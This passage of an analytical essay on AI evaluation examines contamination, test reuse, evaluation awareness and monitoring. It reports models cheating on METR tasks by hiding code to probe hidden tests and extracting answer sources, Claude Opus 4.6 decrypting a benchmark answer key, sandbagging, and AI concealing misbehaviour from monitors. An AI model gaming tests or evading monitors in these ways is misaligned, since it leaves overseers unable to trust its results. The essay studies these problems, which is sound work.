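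OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to draw out details, and another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce parts of some problems or their fixes word for word. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the description and the fix, including the exact line numbers.

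This proves that each model had seen some of the problems. Like a successful adversarial search, it shows that cases exist but not how many, so it does not give a value for r. OpenAI also found evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, and concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also rates the benchmark "Flawed". The case for dropping it is strongest when comparing models that are only a few points apart. A model that scores 80% is probably still more capable than one that scores 20%, unless it has memorised most of the benchmark, which the audit does not show.

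### A test set that everyone reuses

A test can lose severity even if no model ever trains on it, because researchers try many versions of a model on the same test and publish the best one. If 100 versions each have a true accuracy of 80%, and their errors are independent, the best will score about 83% on a test of 1,000 questions.

Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, found a way to look for this problem in image classifiers without collecting new pictures. They estimate the error rate twice. The first estimate is the ordinary share of test pictures that the classifier gets wrong. For the second, they shift each correctly classified picture by a few pixels, to a position where the classifier gets it wrong if there is one. They leave the other pictures alone. The shifts create extra errors, so each error counts for less:

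weight of an error = 1 / (1 + n),

where n is the number of neighbouring pictures that the procedure would shift to that position.

For example, suppose a picture has four equally common versions, A, B, C and D, arranged in a circle so that a small shift turns each into either of its neighbours. The classifier gets only A wrong, so its true error rate is 1/4. The procedure shifts B and D to A, but leaves C alone because the classifier gets both its neighbours right. Three quarters of random pictures therefore end up at A. Each error there counts as 1/3, so the second estimate is also 1/4.

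Now suppose developers have adjusted the classifier until it makes no mistakes on a large test set that contains B, C and D in equal numbers. The ordinary error rate is zero, but the second estimate is 2/3 × 1/3 ≈ 0.22. A gap that large would be very unlikely if the classifier and the test set were independent.

Werpachowski and colleagues first tried the method on ImageNet's 1.27 million training pictures, on which any classifier trained on them must depend. It detected the dependence with 99.9994% confidence. It detected none on the ImageNet test set (p = 0.96), but it also detected none in samples of the training pictures about as large as the test set, where the dependence certainly existed. The training pictures work like a planted failure, and because the method missed it in samples of that size, the clean result on the test set has low severity. Werpachowski and colleagues acknowledge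 that their test may have been too weak.

They have other reasons to doubt that reuse had made ImageNet's test set unreliable. It is large, and training was so expensive that researchers had tried relatively few designs. Models also kept their ranking on the test set rebuilt by Recht and colleagues, which supports the same conclusion. The method is hard to extend to language models. It needs changes that leave a picture equally likely to occur, so an evaluator of language models would need rewordings whose frequency in ordinary use is known.

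### Claims of discovery

Memory is especially hard to rule out when someone claims that a model has discovered something. Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, argues that such claims fail Popper's requirement that a scientific statement be open to refutation. Companies train their models on data that outsiders can't search, and that data may already contain the "discovery" in another language or form. They also update their models, so even the original researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment. Readers also need full transcripts to tell how much of the idea came from the people writing the prompts, and a record of failed attempts to tell whether the successes are typical.

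In one of Mossel's cases, Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao applied an AI system called AlphaEvolve to 67 research problems. Mossel praises the choice of problems and the time limit. But many of the problems had known solutions or partial results in the literature, and the researchers did not publish the full history of prompts and failures. Mossel asks that the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model and the complete transcript all be public before anyone credits a discovery to an AI system.

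Mossel is right about the missing evidence, but "refutability" is probably the wrong name for the problem. Mossel also describes a claim that an AI system had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, and reports that experts later showed many were unstable or trivial variations of known compounds. Critics could therefore refute at least part of the claim without seeing the training data. But such checks are unreliable. Suppose a literature search would find an earlier source 60% of the time when one exists. If the search finds none, the claim of novelty has a severity of only 0.60 against the possibility that the model retrieved the answer.

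Mossel's four conditions would raise that figure, but few commercial models could meet them. The transcript is the easiest to provide, and it would help show whether people supplied the key idea, which is a separate alternative explanation. The narrower claim that a model wrote out a correct proof needs less evidence, because mathematicians can check the proof wherever it came from.

### Three time horizons for one model

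In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

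The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Length of task completed half the time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is far beyond the range its tasks can measure, and that limited range had already constrained its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The lowest figure follows the standard method but depends on how many cheats METR caught and on treating each one as a failure.

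Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, with two honest successes, three honest failures and five cheats. Its success rate is 20% if cheats count as failures, 40% if the evaluator discards them and 70% if they count as successes. If the model had been unable to cheat, it might have succeeded in two to seven of the ten attempts. Discarding the cheats gives the right rate only if the model cheats as often when it could solve the task as when it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding the cheats overstates its success rate.

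An evaluator can narrow that range by closing the loophole and running the task again. Anthropic did this with BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that require long web searches. A review of one set of answers from Claude Opus 4.6 found 11 unintended solutions. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and repeated those questions, eight of the new answers were still correct, and the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Counting all 11 as failures would have understated what the model could do. But with so few cases, the share of such questions that the model could solve without the leaks has a 95% interval from 39% to 94%, and the share may be quite different for METR's long tasks.

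METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It reasonably relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, but this evidence came from outside the test. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, although METR reports that it did not change its conclusions as a result.

The cheating does show that GPT-5.6 Sol can find and exploit flaws in a test environment. Some of those flaws gave away the answers to tasks that take a skilled person many hours.

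### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test can use that knowledge to cheat. Heidari and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.6 doing this on two of BrowseComp's 1,266 problems. After ordinary searches had failed, the model inferred that it was being tested, worked out which test it was and decrypted the answer key.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to say, that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of measuring it. Researchers can ask the model whether an interaction was a test, but the question may prompt a suspicion the model did not have before. They can use a second language model to search the first model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test", but this misses any recognition the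 first model does not write down. Or they can look for signs of recognition in the tested model's internal activity.

The first two measures, recognition when asked and unprompted remarks, can move in opposite directions. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of test situations when asked afterwards, while Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The rate of unprompted remarks about tests fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the same two models. A developer who counted only the remarks would have concluded that test awareness had declined.

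A model may also start to mention tests more often without anyone intending it. In a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Heidari and colleagues note that this training was meant to improve capabilities and included nothing designed to prevent scheming. The model may have become better at recognising tests, or more inclined to mention them.

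A reported rate of awareness means little without the instructions used to score the answers. Heidari and colleagues had a language model rate the answers of several open models for signs of awareness. On a scale from 0 to 3, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt, it rated about 3% to 6% of answers from the fully trained Olmo models above zero. On a scale from 0 to 100, it rated 57% to 67% of answers from the same models above zero.

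To measure a model's awareness of being tested from its internal activity, Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in activity between the two as a gauge. In each of six models, at the layer where the gauge worked best, a random test prompt scored higher on this gauge than a random real conversation over 70% of the time. But the gauge hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, with correlations below 0.19. It may partly respond to the style of benchmark questions, which differs from that of ordinary chat.

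Donnelly and colleagues checked such gauges on a model they had trained to add the sign § to its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, and never to mention that belief in words. With no special instructions, the model added the sign to 90.8% of its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and to 7.7% of its replies in real users' conversations. Three families of tools for reading the model's internal activity, applied before the sign appeared, could not reliably predict when the model would add it.

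This is discouraging, because the planted awareness depended on obvious cues and should have been fairly easy to detect. But a tool that disagreed with the sign was not necessarily wrong, because the sign may have missed some cases of recognition. It never appeared on requests from HarmBench, a safety test, although the original model had mentioned being evaluated on 14% of them.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

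A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and can mention it without acting differently. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) calls for separating recognition, mention and changed behaviour. To study changed behaviour, researchers usually suppress the internal activity associated with awareness and compare how the model behaves with and without that activity.

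Anthropic suppressed Claude Mythos Preview's awareness that it was being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the results, the model became more willing to cooperate with misuse and to follow harmful system prompts, but suppression had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression. So recognising the tests seems to have made some results look better than they should, but not enough to change the ranking of the models.

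Other studies that Heidari and colleagues review give mixed results. Knecht and colleagues added remarks about tests to open models' reasoning, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often. In the Apollo Research and OpenAI study, reasoning about being in a test reduced a model's covert actions, so some of the apparent benefit of training against scheming may have come from recognising the test. Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks without mentioning a test, so a search for such remarks would miss the effect.

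Suppression experiments, like other experiments that alter a model's internal activity, need a matched control because some changes in behaviour may come from damage to the model. When Heidari and colleagues made large alterations of this kind, one of their models gave empty replies.

### Which claims lose support

Test recognition matters most for claims about how rarely a model misbehaves. Suppose the claim is that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1% of conversations, and the model doesn't misbehave in any of 299 random tests. The severity is 0.95 if the model treats tests like any other conversation. In the worst case, it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 45.5% of tests, the figure for Opus 4.6, a true misbehaviour rate of 1% appears as 0.545% in testing, and the severity falls to 0.80. If it recognises 90%, the severity falls to 0.26.

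More tests can make up for the lost severity if the model recognises each test independently of the others. If it recognises 45.5% of tests, 549 clean tests restore the severity to 0.95. But if a feature common to every test, such as the layout of the prompts, reveals that they are tests, the model behaves well throughout and more tests of the same kind do not raise the severity.

Inability claims are vulnerable too, because a model that recognises a test of dangerous skills could sandbag, or deliberately underperform. The testers in the AI Security Institute's game did not always notice when a model sandbagged. Existence claims are hardly affected, because recognising a test doesn't give a model the skill to break into a computer.

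If a model has memorised the answers to a test, its successes are weaker evidence that it can do the task at all, or of how often it will succeed. But if it fails despite having seen the answers, its failure is somewhat better evidence of inability than failure by a model that had never seen them.

### How far the remedies go

Private, newly written questions remove most of the risk of memorisation. If r is 0.3 and memorised answers account for all of it, new questions bring the severity back to nearly 0.95. OpenAI gives the example of GDPval, a benchmark for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the solutions. This takes a lot of work, and the protection lasts only until the questions leak. Authors of public benchmarks can at least protect the files with a password and include marker strings that help developers filter the questions out of training data.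 These measures don't prevent a model from cheating or recognising the test.

Reviewing transcripts is probably the most effective remedy for cheating. If reviewers catch a share d of the cheats, r falls to r(1 − d). With r = 0.3 and d = 0.9, r falls to 0.03 and the severity rises from 0.67 to 0.92. Reviewing transcripts for remarks about tests is a much less effective way to find tests the model has recognised. Opus 4.6 made such remarks in 2.3% of interactions but identified 45.5% of tests when asked, so reviewers might find only about one recognised test in 20.

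We also cannot assume that d will stay high. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour. A METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It added that it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less. The two judgements are consistent, although together they sound like the kind of theory Popper objected to, which fits any result. Open cheating shows that the monitoring can catch cheats of that kind. If the cheating disappeared, no one could tell from the transcripts alone whether the model had stopped or had learned to hide it. Someone would have to measure the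 detection rate again, for instance by planting cheats for the monitors to find.

More realistic tests reduce recognition. The difference between exam questions and real conversations in Donnelly's experiment suggests that the reduction can be large, at least for obvious cues. If realistic prompts lowered recognition from 90% to 10%, the severity of 299 clean tests would rise from 0.26 to 0.93. A realistic test of an attack on a power grid is much harder to build, and a model may learn to notice whatever artificial details remain.

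Monitoring a model after release does not change r for the original test, but it adds evidence from the situations the claim is about. It suits claims about common and minor misconduct, but the evidence comes too late for a failure that could be catastrophic the first time it happens. Developers can get some of the benefit earlier by monitoring a model while only their own staff use it. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 Sol and found several incidents. METR thinks that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to check that its models have not simply become better at evading the monitors, and that an ordinary evaluation before release cannot provide this.
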